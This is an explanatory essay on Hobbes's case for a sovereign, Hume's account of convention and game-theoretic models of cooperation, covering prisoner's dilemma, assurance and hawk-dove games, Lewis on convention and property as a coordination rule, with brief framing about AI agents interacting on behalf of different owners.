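# Social order without a central enforcer: Hobbes, conventions, and cooperation among AI agents

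## What does it mean to have order without an enforcer?

Social order is a stable pattern of behaviour in which people can predict one another and live without constant conflict. Philosophers have long disagreed about what maintains it. Thomas Hobbes claimed in *Leviathan* (1651) that people cannot cooperate securely unless a power over all of them compels them to keep their agreements. A rival tradition runs from the Scottish philosopher David Hume to modern game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Thinkers in this tradition argue that shared habits, reputation and the prospect of losing partners can often sustain cooperation without a ruler. The dispute now also applies to AI agents, which have begun to deal with one another on behalf of different owners.

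Hume illustrated the difficulty with two farmers in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. One man's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if they helped each other harvest in turn, but neither feels any kindness for the other, and each knows it. The man with the later crop expects that his neighbour would have no reason to return his help, so he doesn't offer it. The next day his neighbour doesn't help him either, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

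Hobbes had described much the same trap in chapter 14 of *Leviathan*. When one side delivers now and the other later, "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will performe after". His remedy was a common power with the right and the force to make both sides perform. Hume thought that people could often manage without one. A farmer who expects to need help again next year has a reason to repay the help he gets this year, and a man who breaks a promise exposes himself to "the penalty of never being trusted again". Can people who would gain from a deal get the security they need from one another, or must a common power provide it?

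### Who judges and who punishes

A central enforcer is one party able to compel everyone else in a group to follow its rules. Hobbes calls it the sovereign. A strong neighbour who can bully only half the village is not a central enforcer, because the other half can ignore him. A central enforcer does not have to be a state. A company that runs an online marketplace and can shut out any trader is a central enforcer inside that marketplace, even if it has to obey a court outside it.

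Most everyday rules have no central enforcer. A norm is a shared rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and may punish one another for breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples ranging from the ban on theft to how close people may stand in conversation, and notes that a norm can guide behaviour without anyone writing it down. Enforcement is decentralised when the members of a group apply the penalties themselves. In *What is Law?* (2012), Hadfield and Weingast include cases where a wronged party retaliates, where many people each decide to stop dealing with a cheat, and even where a person's own conscience punishes them.

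There are four arrangements for any rule, depending on who decides that somebody broke it and who punishes the offender.

Some rules need no penalty because nobody gains by breaking them. Hume's example is two men rowing a boat, who must keep time with each other to move at all and do so without any explicit agreement.

Other rules do need a penalty, and the group's members both decide whether someone has broken a rule and impose the penalty. If a farmer breaks his word and his neighbours all refuse to help him at the next harvest, they have enforced a norm without any official.

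A group can also have a common body interpret the rules while the members enforce them. In Hadfield and Weingast's model of this case, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can cut costs at the expense of either. Only a joint boycott would deter the seller, but each buyer judges deliveries by private standards the other cannot see, so neither can tell when the other has a fair complaint. A guild or a council of elders can remove the ambiguity by publicly declaring what counts as a wrong, though it cannot make anyone act on the ruling. Each buyer then has a selfish reason to join a boycott on the other's behalf, because staying out would show that joint boycotts no longer work and so end the buyer's own protection. Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an arrangement can be stable. They do not model how it starts, though they point to medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as places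 that seem to have had something like it.

Finally, a sovereign can impose the rules, which is Hobbes's arrangement.

The phrase "no central enforcer" excludes only a sovereign. It covers rules that need no penalty, rules that members enforce, and rules that a common body interprets but members enforce. Order without a central enforcer can therefore still involve penalties and institutions.

### Four games

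Whether a group can do without a sovereign depends a good deal on what its members can gain by breaking the rules. Game theorists show these incentives in payoff tables. In each table below, one party picks a row and the other picks a column, and each cell gives the row party's payoff first. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice.

The parties can be people, firms, states or AI agents. An AI agent is a software system that chooses and takes actions to complete a task. It is now usually built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. The meaning of the numbers is less obvious for an AI agent. They might measure its success at the assigned task or the profit of the firm that runs it, and an action that improves one may not improve the other.

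The farmers' problem is a **prisoner's dilemma**:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here cooperating means helping with the other farmer's harvest, and defecting means staying at home. If the neighbour helps, a farmer gets 5 by staying at home and 3 by helping. If the neighbour stays at home, the farmer gets 1 by staying at home and 0 by helping. Defecting is better either way, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each gets 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by helping each other. The result is the same when the farmers act on successive days, as Hume's do. A farmer who has already received help would stay at home, since 5 is more than 3. The farmer who acts first foresees this and also stays at home, since 1 is more than 0.

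The farmers lack a reason to comply. More confidence in each other would not give them one, since a farmer who was certain of his neighbour's help would do best to accept it and give nothing back.

The example also shows that an equilibrium is not the same as social order, since mutual defection is stable and predictable without being cooperative. In *The Cement of Society* (1989), Jon Elster distinguishes order as predictable behaviour from order as cooperation, and argues that norms clearly help with the first but may or may not help with the second.

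A penalty can supply the missing reason, and the numbers show why it matters who imposes it. Suppose that a sovereign fines every defector 3. Defecting now pays 2 against a cooperator and −2 against another defector, while cooperating still pays 3 and 0, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. (Any fine above 2 will do if the sovereign catches every breach. If it catches half of them, the fine has to exceed 4.)

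Now suppose the members do the punishing instead, and only those who kept the rule punish those who broke it. A party that defects against a cooperator loses 3 and ends up with 2, while one that defects against another defector goes unpunished and gets 1. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, because nobody punishes defection when everyone defects. This version is optimistic, since it ignores what punishers lose by punishing.

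Two equilibria, one good and one bad, are also the mark of the **assurance game**, or stag hunt:

| | Other restrains | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Attack** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each party gets its highest payoff, 4, from joint restraint, so neither wants to exploit the other, and each would hold back if sure that the other would. But a party that holds back while the other attacks gets 0, and attacking yields 3 whatever the other does. Joint restraint and joint attack are both equilibria. According to *Assuring Cooperation* (2010), self-interest gives a reason to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game it gives reasons both to cooperate and to defect.

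The parties lack assurance about each other, and the table shows how much of it they need. If the other party will show restraint with probability *p*, then restraint is worth 4*p* on average and attack is worth 3, so restraint is the better bet only when *p* is above three quarters. Somebody who thinks a stranger 70 per cent likely to be peaceful should still attack. (The exact threshold depends on the numbers. A joint attack that pays 3 each makes war look rather comfortable; lower that figure to 1 and the threshold drops to one half, with both equilibria still in place.)

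In **pure coordination** the conflict of interest disappears altogether:

| | Other goes left | Other goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Both outcomes are equilibria, neither is better than the other, and nobody is tempted to cheat. But the drivers can both mean well and still collide, and if each picks a side at random, they will match only half the time. They need a shared expectation about which side to take, which a convention provides. A convention is roughly a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it.

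The last table is the **hawk–dove game**, a contest over some good that both parties want:

| | Other fights | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the other party is going to fight, yielding is better (0 against −1). If the other is going to yield, fighting is better (2 against 1). So there are two equilibria in which one party fights and takes the good while the other yields. Both would like to avoid a fight, but each wants the other to yield, and they have no way to settle who will. They may therefore end up in a third equilibrium, in which each chooses at random and fights half the time. One encounter in four then leads to a fight, and each party averages only ½. A rule that whoever already holds the good keeps it would do better. Nobody would have to fight, and a party that was the holder as often as the newcomer would average 1.

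The games differ in what happens when one party moves first and the other sees the move. Pure coordination becomes trivial, because the second driver matches the first. In the assurance game, the first party restrains itself, and the second sees this and does the same, because it prefers a payoff of 4 to 3. In hawk–dove, whoever moves first wins the contest. In the prisoner's dilemma, moving first does not produce cooperation, as the farmers found.

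### Which game is life without government?

Hobbes and his critics disagree partly about which of these tables describes the state of nature, his name for life without a common power to enforce agreements. Schaefer and Sohn (2021) survey the attempts to decide in *Unravelling into war*. John Rawls called Hobbes's state of nature the "classical example" of the prisoner's dilemma, and David Gauthier agreed, likening it to the problem of getting rival states to disarm. If Rawls and Gauthier are right, goodwill and good information will not bring peace, so something has to change the payoffs.

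Not all of Hobbes's people have prisoner's dilemma preferences. Some of them, he writes, "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", and they attack out of fear because they cannot tell whom they are dealing with. In a prisoner's dilemma, attacking is the better choice even against somebody harmless, so fear is not needed to explain it. Gregory Kavka's version, in which the same parties meet repeatedly, has the same defect. It also predicts neither war nor peace, because endless repetition can make cooperation worthwhile but can equally sustain many other patterns.

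Michael Moehler therefore proposed the assurance game, which treats distrust as the main cause of conflict. Schaefer and Sohn think this is an improvement but object that it leaves out the aggressive people whom Hobbes plainly describes. Hobbes's conclusion also doesn't follow from the game, because peace is an equilibrium too, and people who can talk or act in turn have a fair chance of reaching it.

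*Why We Can't All Just Get Along* (2002) combines the two games in one population, where "dominators" play as if in a prisoner's dilemma and "moderates" as if in an assurance game. Dominators always attack. With the payoffs in the tables above, a moderate who cannot tell the types apart will show restraint only if at least three in four strangers will do the same. Once dominators make up more than a quarter of the population, every moderate therefore attacks too, even when two moderates meet and both want peace. This seems closer to Hobbes than either game alone, but it makes his conclusion depend on facts about the population, such as how common dominators are and how well people can recognise them. A critic can reasonably say that these vary from place to place.

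According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Hume thought Hobbes had the order of explanation wrong. Hobbes derives government from a contract, but Hume held that contracts and promises already rest on convention, so they could not arise in a pure state of nature. A seminar handout on Hobbes, Pomona College's *Prisoner's dilemma and coordination games* (2013), brings out a related problem. It treats war, exchange and obedience to law as prisoner's dilemmas, but the choice of a sovereign as a coordination game. One party prefers Charles and the other prefers Oliver (names presumably taken from the English Civil War), but both would rather accept the other man than fail to agree. Since no sovereign exists yet to impose the answer, people have to solve at least that one problem without an enforcer.

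## Why did Hobbes think that order needs a sovereign?

In chapters 13 to 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues from human nature to the need for a sovereign. He starts with people who are roughly equal and mostly want to stay alive, and tries to show that they will be at war whenever no power rules them all. His argument doesn't require many of them to be wicked, and modern game theorists have put a lot of work into finding how few it needs.

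### From equality to war

When Hobbes calls people equal, he means that the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who feel the same danger. Cleverness doesn't change this much. Hobbes takes the fact that every man is content with his own share of wisdom as evidence that nature has shared it out equally. So nobody is strong enough to feel safe or weak enough to give up hope of getting what he wants.

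Hobbes next argues that competition makes enemies of two people who want something they can't both have. Somebody who plants a field or builds a good house can expect others to join forces to take it, and perhaps his liberty or his life as well. The invaders then face the same danger from other invaders.

People in this position distrust one another, which Hobbes calls diffidence. Diffidence leads to anticipation, his word for attacking first out of fear of being attacked. He thinks the most reasonable way for people to be safe is to master as many others as possible, by force or trickery, until nobody left could threaten them. Some people also conquer more than their safety requires because they enjoy it. This makes them stronger, so even those who would gladly live within modest bounds can't survive for long by defence alone.

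Gregory Kavka doubted that attacking first is always the safest course. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, reports Kavka's objection that an attacker exposes himself to his victims' defensive violence and identifies himself as an especially dangerous person whom others should eliminate first. Hobbes's argument requires the gain from striking first to outweigh these risks, and he doesn't show that it always does.

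The last cause of quarrel is glory. Everyone wants his companions to value him as highly as he values himself, and without a common power to restrain them, people will fight over a word or a smile. Schaefer and Sohn point out that a reputation for strength attracts allies, while people who seem weak are more likely to be attacked, so even a modest person has a practical reason to avenge an insult.

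For Hobbes, people are at war for as long as everyone knows that others are willing to fight and nobody has assurance to the contrary, even when no one is fighting. He compares war to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Nobody farms, builds or trades during such a war, because nobody can count on keeping the results, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

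Hobbes also offers some evidence. His readers lock their doors and even their chests at night, although laws and armed officers protect them. He mentions civil wars too, and peoples in America who he believed had no government beyond small families (he gives no source for this). Another of his examples slightly weakens his case. Kings have no power above them, and they face one another like gladiators with their weapons pointed. Yet he admits that the same misery doesn't follow, because the kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects". So the absence of a common power isn't always ruinous, and much depends on who the parties are and how much a surprise attack would harm them.

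### Why promises are not enough

People who understand this trap could agree to leave it. Hobbes's first two laws of nature, which he thought people could discover by reason, are to seek peace and to give up the right to take whatever they like if others will do the same. Neither law requires anyone to give up that right alone, since others could then prey on him.

An agreement to disarm is a covenant, a contract in which at least one side has to perform later and the other has to trust it. Hobbes thinks that in the state of nature, any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant that neither side has yet performed. The suspicion has to come from something new, since a fear that didn't stop a man from promising can't excuse him from performing. Hobbes considers what might make people keep their promises without a sovereign. Pride in keeping them is too rare to rely on. Fear of God gives some force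 to oaths. Fear of other people is usually stronger, but in the state of nature it does little to make people keep their promises, because nobody can tell who is more powerful until they have fought.

Hobbes thought that joining a group doesn't solve the problem either. A small band isn't safe, because a few extra men on the other side would be enough to defeat it. In a large crowd where everyone follows his own judgement, people waste their strength on disputes, and an alliance against a common enemy falls apart after the victory. Hobbes argues that bees and ants can live together without a government because, unlike people, they don't compete for honour and can't use words to make evil look good.

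Hobbes concludes that people need a permanent common power, which they can create only by giving all their strength to one man or one assembly. Each person agrees with every other to give up his right of governing himself to this ruler, on condition that the other does so too. The ruler can then threaten anyone who breaks an agreement with a punishment greater than the gain from breaking it. Whoever carries out his side of an agreement first no longer takes an unreasonable risk, so ordinary covenants become valid.

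### The Foole

In chapter 15 Hobbes answers an imaginary opponent, whom scholars call the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one counts as injustice. He asks why he shouldn't break one when doing so benefits him, especially if he would gain so much, such as a kingdom, that he would no longer have to fear anybody's anger.

Hobbes holds that if neither side has performed and nobody can make them, there is no valid covenant to break. The Foole's question therefore arises only if the other party has already performed or some power can compel performance. Even then, Hobbes argues, breaking faith is unreasonable. We should judge a choice by what the person could foresee, so treachery that happens to succeed may still have been unreasonable. And in a state of war, nobody survives without confederates. A man who shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his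 helpers can join or stay in an alliance only if its members misjudge him, which he can't count on.

This is an argument from reputation, close to Hume's "penalty of never being trusted again", and it needs no sovereign, which is a problem for Hobbes. If the threat of exclusion gives the second party a good enough reason to perform, the first party has some assurance, and covenants in the state of nature are less hopeless than Hobbes claimed. If the threat is too weak for that, he hasn't answered the Foole.

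Hobbes's reply to the Foole probably works best against people who cheat openly among neighbours who will remember. Moehler cites later work by the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf that supports Hobbes's claim if past behaviour is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The reply probably fails against some breaches, because a Foole who cheats in secret or moves on to strangers has much less to fear.

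Moehler therefore relies on the sovereign to deter the Foole by punishing every defection he discovers, with exclusion or even death. In Moehler's example, a Foole expects to get 6 if he cheats undetected and −2 if the sovereign catches him. If he thinks he has a three in eight chance of being caught, he expects an average of only 3 from cheating, less than the 4 he would get from joint cooperation. The sovereign can deter him without catching every cheat if the punishment is harsh enough.

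### How many aggressors does the argument need?

*Leviathan* leaves open how many people must be aggressive before everyone fights, and how much people must know about one another, so anyone who builds a formal model has to decide both.

In Gauthier's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, war is certain but fear plays no role. Kavka and Jean Hampton, an American political philosopher, let the same people meet repeatedly. If everyone knows which meeting will be the last, both sides still defect every time. They will defect in the last meeting because there is no later cooperation to lose. Since they will defect then whatever happens, they also have no reason to cooperate in the meeting before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

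Hampton assumes endless meetings, in which cooperation can be in people's interest, so she attributes war to short-sightedness. Some people, she thinks, treat each meeting as if it were the only one. Schaefer and Sohn object that violence would then break out only when somebody foolish is involved, whereas Hobbes thinks that sensible people attack too. Moehler agrees with Hampton that some people may misjudge their situation, but he thinks that far-sighted people would also fail to cooperate, because they can't be sure what others will do.

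Moehler reads the state of nature as an assurance game, based on how Hobbes separates his laws of nature. The second law tells people to lay down their right to everything if others will, and the third tells them to keep their covenants. Moehler infers that people face two problems at different times. To leave the state of nature, they need only assurance that others will leave it too, and the temptation to cheat arises after they have founded a society. With his payoffs, restraint earns 4 if the other side shows restraint and −2 if it attacks, while attacking earns 3 if the other side shows restraint and 0 if it attacks. Restraint therefore has the higher expected payoff when the chance that the other side shows restraint is above two thirds. Schaefer and Sohn doubt the inference about timing, since both laws could deal with problems that people already have in the state of nature.

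In 2015, Hun Chung modeled moderates and dominators in a single game, where each person knows his own type but has to estimate the other's. According to Schaefer and Sohn, Chung proves that war is the only equilibrium if dominators make up a substantial part of the population or if people place an arbitrarily high value on their own lives.

A variation on the assurance game shows how these two conditions are related. (The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Chung.) If both players show restraint, each gets 4. A player who attacks gets 3 whatever the other does, and a player who shows restraint against an attacker loses *L*. If the other player shows restraint with probability *p*, the average payoff from showing restraint is 4*p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This is at least 3 only if *p* is at least (3 + *L*)/(4 + *L*).

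Dominators never show restraint, so *p* can't be higher than the share of moderates in the population. Once dominators make up more than 1/(4 + *L*) of the population, every moderate does better by attacking, and war is the only equilibrium.

| Loss from restraint against an attacker (*L*) | Chance of restraint that a moderate needs | Share of dominators above which war is the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
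| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 6 | 90% | 10% |
| 96 | 99% | 1% |

A moderate who attacks a peaceful stranger gives up only 1 (he gets 3 instead of 4), while a moderate who trusts the wrong stranger may lose his life. If he sees the stakes that way, one dominator in a hundred is enough to make him attack everybody, as the last row shows. When dominators are rarer than that, peace becomes possible but isn't guaranteed, because joint attack remains an equilibrium.

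The threshold can also move without any change in people's characters. A sovereign could reduce *L*, but a strong wall or a loyal neighbour also reduces it, and moderates can then live with more dominators among them.

Schaefer and Sohn's main objection is that Chung has to let the value of life, *L*, rise without limit to rule out peace however rare dominators are. For any finite *L*, peace is still possible if dominators are rare enough. But if *L* rises without limit, people would refuse any act of kindness that carried the slightest risk to themselves. That conflicts with Chung's aim of deriving war without treating everybody as an egoist, and with a passage in which Hobbes grants that a painful enough life can lead men to count death as a good. Schaefer and Sohn also object to having only two types, because Hobbes's remark that some people pursue conquest further than their security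 requires is compatible with any number of degrees.

Vanderschraaf's model needs fewer aggressors to produce war because it drops the assumption that people reason their way to an equilibrium. In *War or peace?*, Vanderschraaf (2006) argues that once a population contains different types, deductive models have to assume an unrealistic amount of common knowledge. The moderates and dominators in his simulation have no such knowledge. They meet repeatedly and adjust their behaviour as they learn from experience. The population can settle into peace or war depending on where it starts, but a small percentage of dominators can be enough to draw everyone into war, as moderates gradually come to behave like them.

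Schaefer and Sohn object that the simulated population goes to war only when it includes dominators, whereas Hobbes derives anticipation in chapter 13 before he mentions anyone who enjoys conquest. They also object that a simulation shows only what happens under particular settings, whereas Hobbes wanted to deduce war from definitions, as in geometry. They accept that the second objection is about fidelity to Hobbes, not the quality of the model.

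In their model, two strangers receive $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $3 and the other nothing. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but the strangers also care about how their winnings compare. A modest person's satisfaction is her own money minus α times the gap between the two sums, where α measures her dislike of inequality. (Dominators have a negative α and enjoy being ahead.) Defecting against a cooperator is worth 3 − 3α to her, which is less than the 2 she gets from joint cooperation if α is above one third. People whose α is below one third always defect. Someone whose α is higher will cooperate if she thinks the probability that the other person will cooperate is at least ½ + 1/(6α).

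Nobody can observe anyone else's α, but everyone knows how common each value is. Suppose the values run evenly from 0.2 to 1. About 17 per cent of people are below one third and always defect, so at most 83 per cent can cooperate. At that rate, cooperation is too risky for everyone with an α below 0.5. If they defect as well, at most 62.5 per cent can cooperate. But the most modest person, with an α of 1, needs a two-thirds chance that the other person will cooperate, so nobody cooperates. People can work this out before any of them has met a defector. Schaefer and Sohn prove that when the values run evenly up to 1, any share of unconditional defectors, however small, has the same effect. Someone can dislike being ahead and still be an unconditional defector, if the dislike is too weak to make them turn down the extra dollar.

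The result depends heavily on the top of that range. Schaefer and Sohn say it requires a population that isn't too altruistic. If α runs evenly from 0.2 to 2, about 7 per cent of people still always defect, but their formula gives an equilibrium in which five in six cooperate. In the original population, a tiny minority could destroy cooperation because so many others needed to be nearly certain that their partners would cooperate. The reasoning also requires everyone to know that everyone else is rational, the kind of assumption Vanderschraaf considers unrealistic.

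None of these models is evidence that actual people without a government would fight. Schaefer and Sohn count a model as successful only if war is its sole equilibrium, because they want to reconstruct Hobbes's argument and war is his conclusion. The models do make his conclusion more plausible when trusting the wrong person is very dangerous and people can't tell whom to trust. Under those conditions, a small minority can lead a mostly peaceful population to fight.

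### Who makes the sovereign's agents obey?

Even if the state of nature is as bad as Hobbes says, his remedy appears circular. People create the sovereign by a covenant in which each gives up his right on condition that the others do. If nobody will keep a covenant without a power over him, nobody will keep this one. But if people can keep this one, perhaps they could keep others too, and it is less clear why they need a sovereign.

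Hobbes removes part of the difficulty by having the subjects make the covenant only among themselves. The sovereign promises them nothing, so nobody has to hold him to a promise, but the subjects still have to keep their promises to one another. Hobbes also allows that a ruler can gain power by conquest, sparing his enemies' lives if they submit. But a conqueror needs an army, and his soldiers have to obey him before he has conquered anybody.

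The problem continues after the sovereign is established. By Hobbes's own premise about equality, even the weakest subject could kill the ruler. The ruler is powerful only because other people carry out his orders, as Hobbes says when he writes that the sovereign's acts are "performed by the strength of them all". If soldiers make the people obey, who makes the soldiers obey? A second group of soldiers would raise the same question.

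Hampton argues in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) that choosing and obeying a ruler is a coordination problem. People only have to settle on one candidate, as in the choice between Charles and Oliver. Nobody has to keep a promise against his own interest, so people can establish a sovereign without an earlier one to enforce their agreement. Kavka also proposed a two-stage coordination game to explain how they do this, though Moehler thinks it departs from Hobbes's text.

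Obedience can sustain itself in much the same way. Suppose a ruler orders a guard to arrest a rebel. If the guard expects the other guards to obey, he has reason to obey too, because they will arrest him if he refuses. If he expects them to refuse, obeying is dangerous because he will face the rebel's friends alone. It is an equilibrium for all the guards to obey, and another for all of them to refuse, so the ruler doesn't need a second set of guards to police the first. The ruler's order has force because each guard expects the others to act on it, and it can lose that force quickly if their expectations change. This fits Hobbes's warning, in his reply to the Foole, that a man who gains the throne by rebellion teaches others to do the same.

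The answer has limits. A man who would rather fight than live under Oliver isn't in a coordination game with Oliver's supporters. Neither are two rivals who each want the crown more than they want peace, so the dominators who made a sovereign seem necessary can also make it harder to agree on one. Even people who would accept either candidate may hold out for their favourite, hoping the other side will give way first.

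If Hampton is right, much of Hobbes's case still holds. A ruler whom most people obey can make defection unprofitable in a prisoner's dilemma and protect moderates who would otherwise attack out of fear. A large population of strangers may also find it easier to coordinate on one ruler than for each pair to assure each other separately.

The case for absolute power is weaker. Hobbes holds that no covenant can take away a man's right to resist someone who comes to kill him. Hampton argues that subjects who keep this right also keep judging for themselves whether obeying makes them safer, so the ruler holds power only while enough of them think it does.

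Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword "are but words" also needs qualification. The sovereign himself depends on decentralised enforcement, because the people who enforce his orders also discipline one another. If guards will punish a deserter because each expects the others to join in, traders might boycott a cheat for the same reason, without a ruler's order. They would first need to share an expectation about what counts as cheating and how everyone will respond.

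## How can a convention arise and hold without agreement or force?

Traders who want to boycott a cheat need to know how the other traders will respond, and they have no sovereign to tell them. Hume thought people could learn what to expect from one another through experience, without anyone proposing a rule or promising to keep it. Game theorists have since turned his idea into a theory of convention. The theory explains well how drivers settle on one side of the road, but it is harder to say whether it also explains why people leave one another's property alone.

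### Hume on possessions

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, another section of the *Treatise*, Hume begins by explaining why only some goods are worth taking. Nobody can take away the pleasures of another person's mind. An attacker can injure somebody's body but gains no use of it. But possessions are as useful to a thief as to their owner, and there are never enough to satisfy everyone.

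In Hume's account, a man notices that he will do better by leaving his neighbour's goods alone if the neighbour leaves his alone. The neighbour notices the same thing, and once each has shown this to the other, both act on it. Hume says their convention is "not of the nature of a promise", and compares the neighbours to two men who row a boat together without having promised to. The rule about possessions "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression", as people repeatedly suffer from breaking it and grow more confident that others will keep it. Hume thought languages and money developed in the same way.

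Hobbes's people have no such experience to draw on, because they start out at war. Hume calls this state of nature "a mere philosophical fiction". In his view, people have always lived in families, where parents stop children from fighting over things, so children grow up with a simple version of the rule. People don't need to be good to follow it, because even the greedy acquire far more in a peaceful society than by grabbing what they can.

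Respecting property differs from rowing because one person can gain by breaking the convention. If a rower stops pulling, the boat turns in a circle and he gains nothing, but a thief gains a good deal if everyone else goes on respecting property. Hume partly admits this. He says that a single honest act may impoverish a man, and that the public may lose too, as when somebody returns a fortune to a miser. He defends the scheme of property as a whole, not every act within it, but a scheme can benefit everyone without giving each person a reason to do his part.

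### Where the first expectation comes from

Even people who want the same outcome need a way to arrive at the same choice. The American economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Any other place would have worked if both friends had gone there. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point.

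His example of a couple who lose each other in a department store shows why people need one. The wife can't just go where her husband would go if he were alone, because he is trying to go where he expects her to go, which depends on where she expects him to go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure it is obvious to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) suggests that if they both love cappuccino, they will probably meet at the coffee bar.

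The American philosopher David Lewis used this idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain how a lasting practice can start without an agreement. According to *David Lewis on Convention*, by Lepore and Stone, people who face a coordination problem for the first time do whatever occurs to them. Sometimes their choices match, because similar things occur to similar people. They rely on that success as a precedent next time, and after enough successes everybody expects the same thing. This account avoids the old puzzle of how people could have agreed on the first words when they would have needed words to do so.

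A precedent can be ambiguous, however. *The Ambiguity of Precedent* (2012), a blog post on Lewis, picks out his example of a telephone call. Suppose that Ann phoned Ben yesterday, the line went dead, and Ann rang back. Today Ben phones Ann, and the line goes dead again. If yesterday's precedent was that Ann rings back, she should ring. If it was that the original caller rings back, Ben should. When both ring at once, neither gets through. (In Oberlin, where Lewis grew up, the original caller redialled.)

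Some philosophers doubt that focal points explain much. Margaret Gilbert objects that people have no reason to choose an option just because it stands out, unless they already know that others will choose it too. Brian Skyrms thinks that conventions can evolve without focal points. In the models he uses, behaviour that does better than average spreads through a population, and chance differences at the start determine which convention the population ends up with.

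Robert Sugden, an English economist, replies that people can't learn from experience unless some patterns stand out to them. If drivers have kept left every day so far, their behaviour fits both the rule "always keep left" and the rule "keep left until Friday and then keep right". Drivers who expect the first pattern to continue already share a sense of which patterns are natural. Sugden's reply seems right for people, who generalise from examples. It is weaker if individuals inherit a behaviour and infer nothing.

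### Lewis's definition

Amadae (2011), in *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis’ Convention*, reproduces Lewis's final definition, which allows for exceptions. Take a population that keeps facing the same kind of situation, and a regularity R in how its members behave. R is a convention if five things are true in almost every instance, and if it is common knowledge that they are true:

1. **Almost everyone follows R.** Gilbert thinks this is too strict, since a circle of friends may have a convention of sending thank-you notes that few of them still send.
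2. **Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to follow R.** Otherwise their matching behaviour might be a coincidence.
3. **Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.** In the cases Lewis had in mind, as Sugden puts it in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, people care a lot about whether they coordinate and little about how.
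4. **When almost everyone follows R, almost everyone wants any remaining person to follow it too.** This excludes mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma. A defector can't do better by changing his own choice, but he would be delighted if the other party cooperated.
5. **There is a rival regularity that people would want one another to follow in the same way, if almost everyone already followed it.** Everybody sleeps, but sleeping isn't a convention, because there is no alternative to it.

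Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing the same fact, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Two diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face but not her own, so each already knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped her face. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if the other had seen only clean faces, she would have realised that she was the messy one and wiped her face. Since the other did not, each concludes that her own face must be messy too, and both wipe their faces at the next ring.

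Each diner already knew that somebody had sauce on her face, but the cook's remark let her know that the other knew it too. Neither could have worked out whether her own face was messy without knowing this. Lewis thinks conventions must be common knowledge in the same way. Each driver keeps left because she expects others to, she knows that they expect the same of her, and so on.

Driving on the left meets all five conditions. Nearly everyone in Britain does it and expects others to, each driver wants the others to do it too, and keeping right would work equally well if everyone did that. A currency also meets them. Prisoners of war, for example, have settled on cigarettes as money without central guidance. A prisoner who doesn't smoke will accept cigarettes for his bread if he expects to buy soap with them, and they become more useful to him as more prisoners accept them.

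A rule that people follow only out of fear isn't a convention. Suppose an occupying army shoots anyone it finds outdoors after dark. The residents all stay in and expect their neighbours to do the same. But a resident would stay in even if every neighbour went out, so his reason doesn't depend on what they do. He needn't want them to obey either, and may hope that a few will go out and distract the patrols. There is also no alternative practice he would join if the others did, since the army would still shoot him.

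People follow many rules for both kinds of reason. The police fine people who drive on the wrong side, but a driver who expects oncoming traffic to keep left will keep left even on a road with no police. Like the ruler's guards, the soldiers who enforce the curfew may obey their commander because each expects the others to obey.

### Conventions for settling a contest

Drivers have nothing to fight about, but in the hawk–dove game each party wants the other to yield. If the parties have no way to tell who should yield, they may fight half the time and get an average payoff of ½.

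If holders fight and newcomers yield, people who are in each role half the time average 1, and nobody gains by breaking the rule alone. A holder who yielded would get 1 instead of 2, and a newcomer who fought would get −1 instead of 0. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied this rule in contests between animals and called it the bourgeois strategy. Sugden argues that it could emerge among people as a convention of property.

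A small difference in behaviour can start such a convention. Suppose everybody fights half the time, and then holders begin to fight 60 per cent of the time. A newcomer who fights averages 0.2 (a 60 per cent chance of −1 and a 40 per cent chance of 2), while one who yields averages 0.4, so newcomers learn to yield more often. If they yield 60 per cent of the time, a holder averages 0.8 by fighting and 0.6 by yielding, so holders learn to fight even more often. The difference between the two roles keeps growing until holders always fight and newcomers always yield.

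The same reasoning works if newcomers become bolder instead. They end up taking the good every time, holders always give way, and people who are in each role half the time again average 1. So respect for possession is a convention, not a requirement of reason. The reverse rule has practical disadvantages that the payoffs leave out, since few people would plant a field that the next visitor could take. That makes respect for possession more useful, but both rules are equilibria. Hume thought that people often chose among property rules by "the imagination, or the more frivolous properties of our thought and conception". People can easily see who already holds a thing, which probably makes possession a natural focal point.

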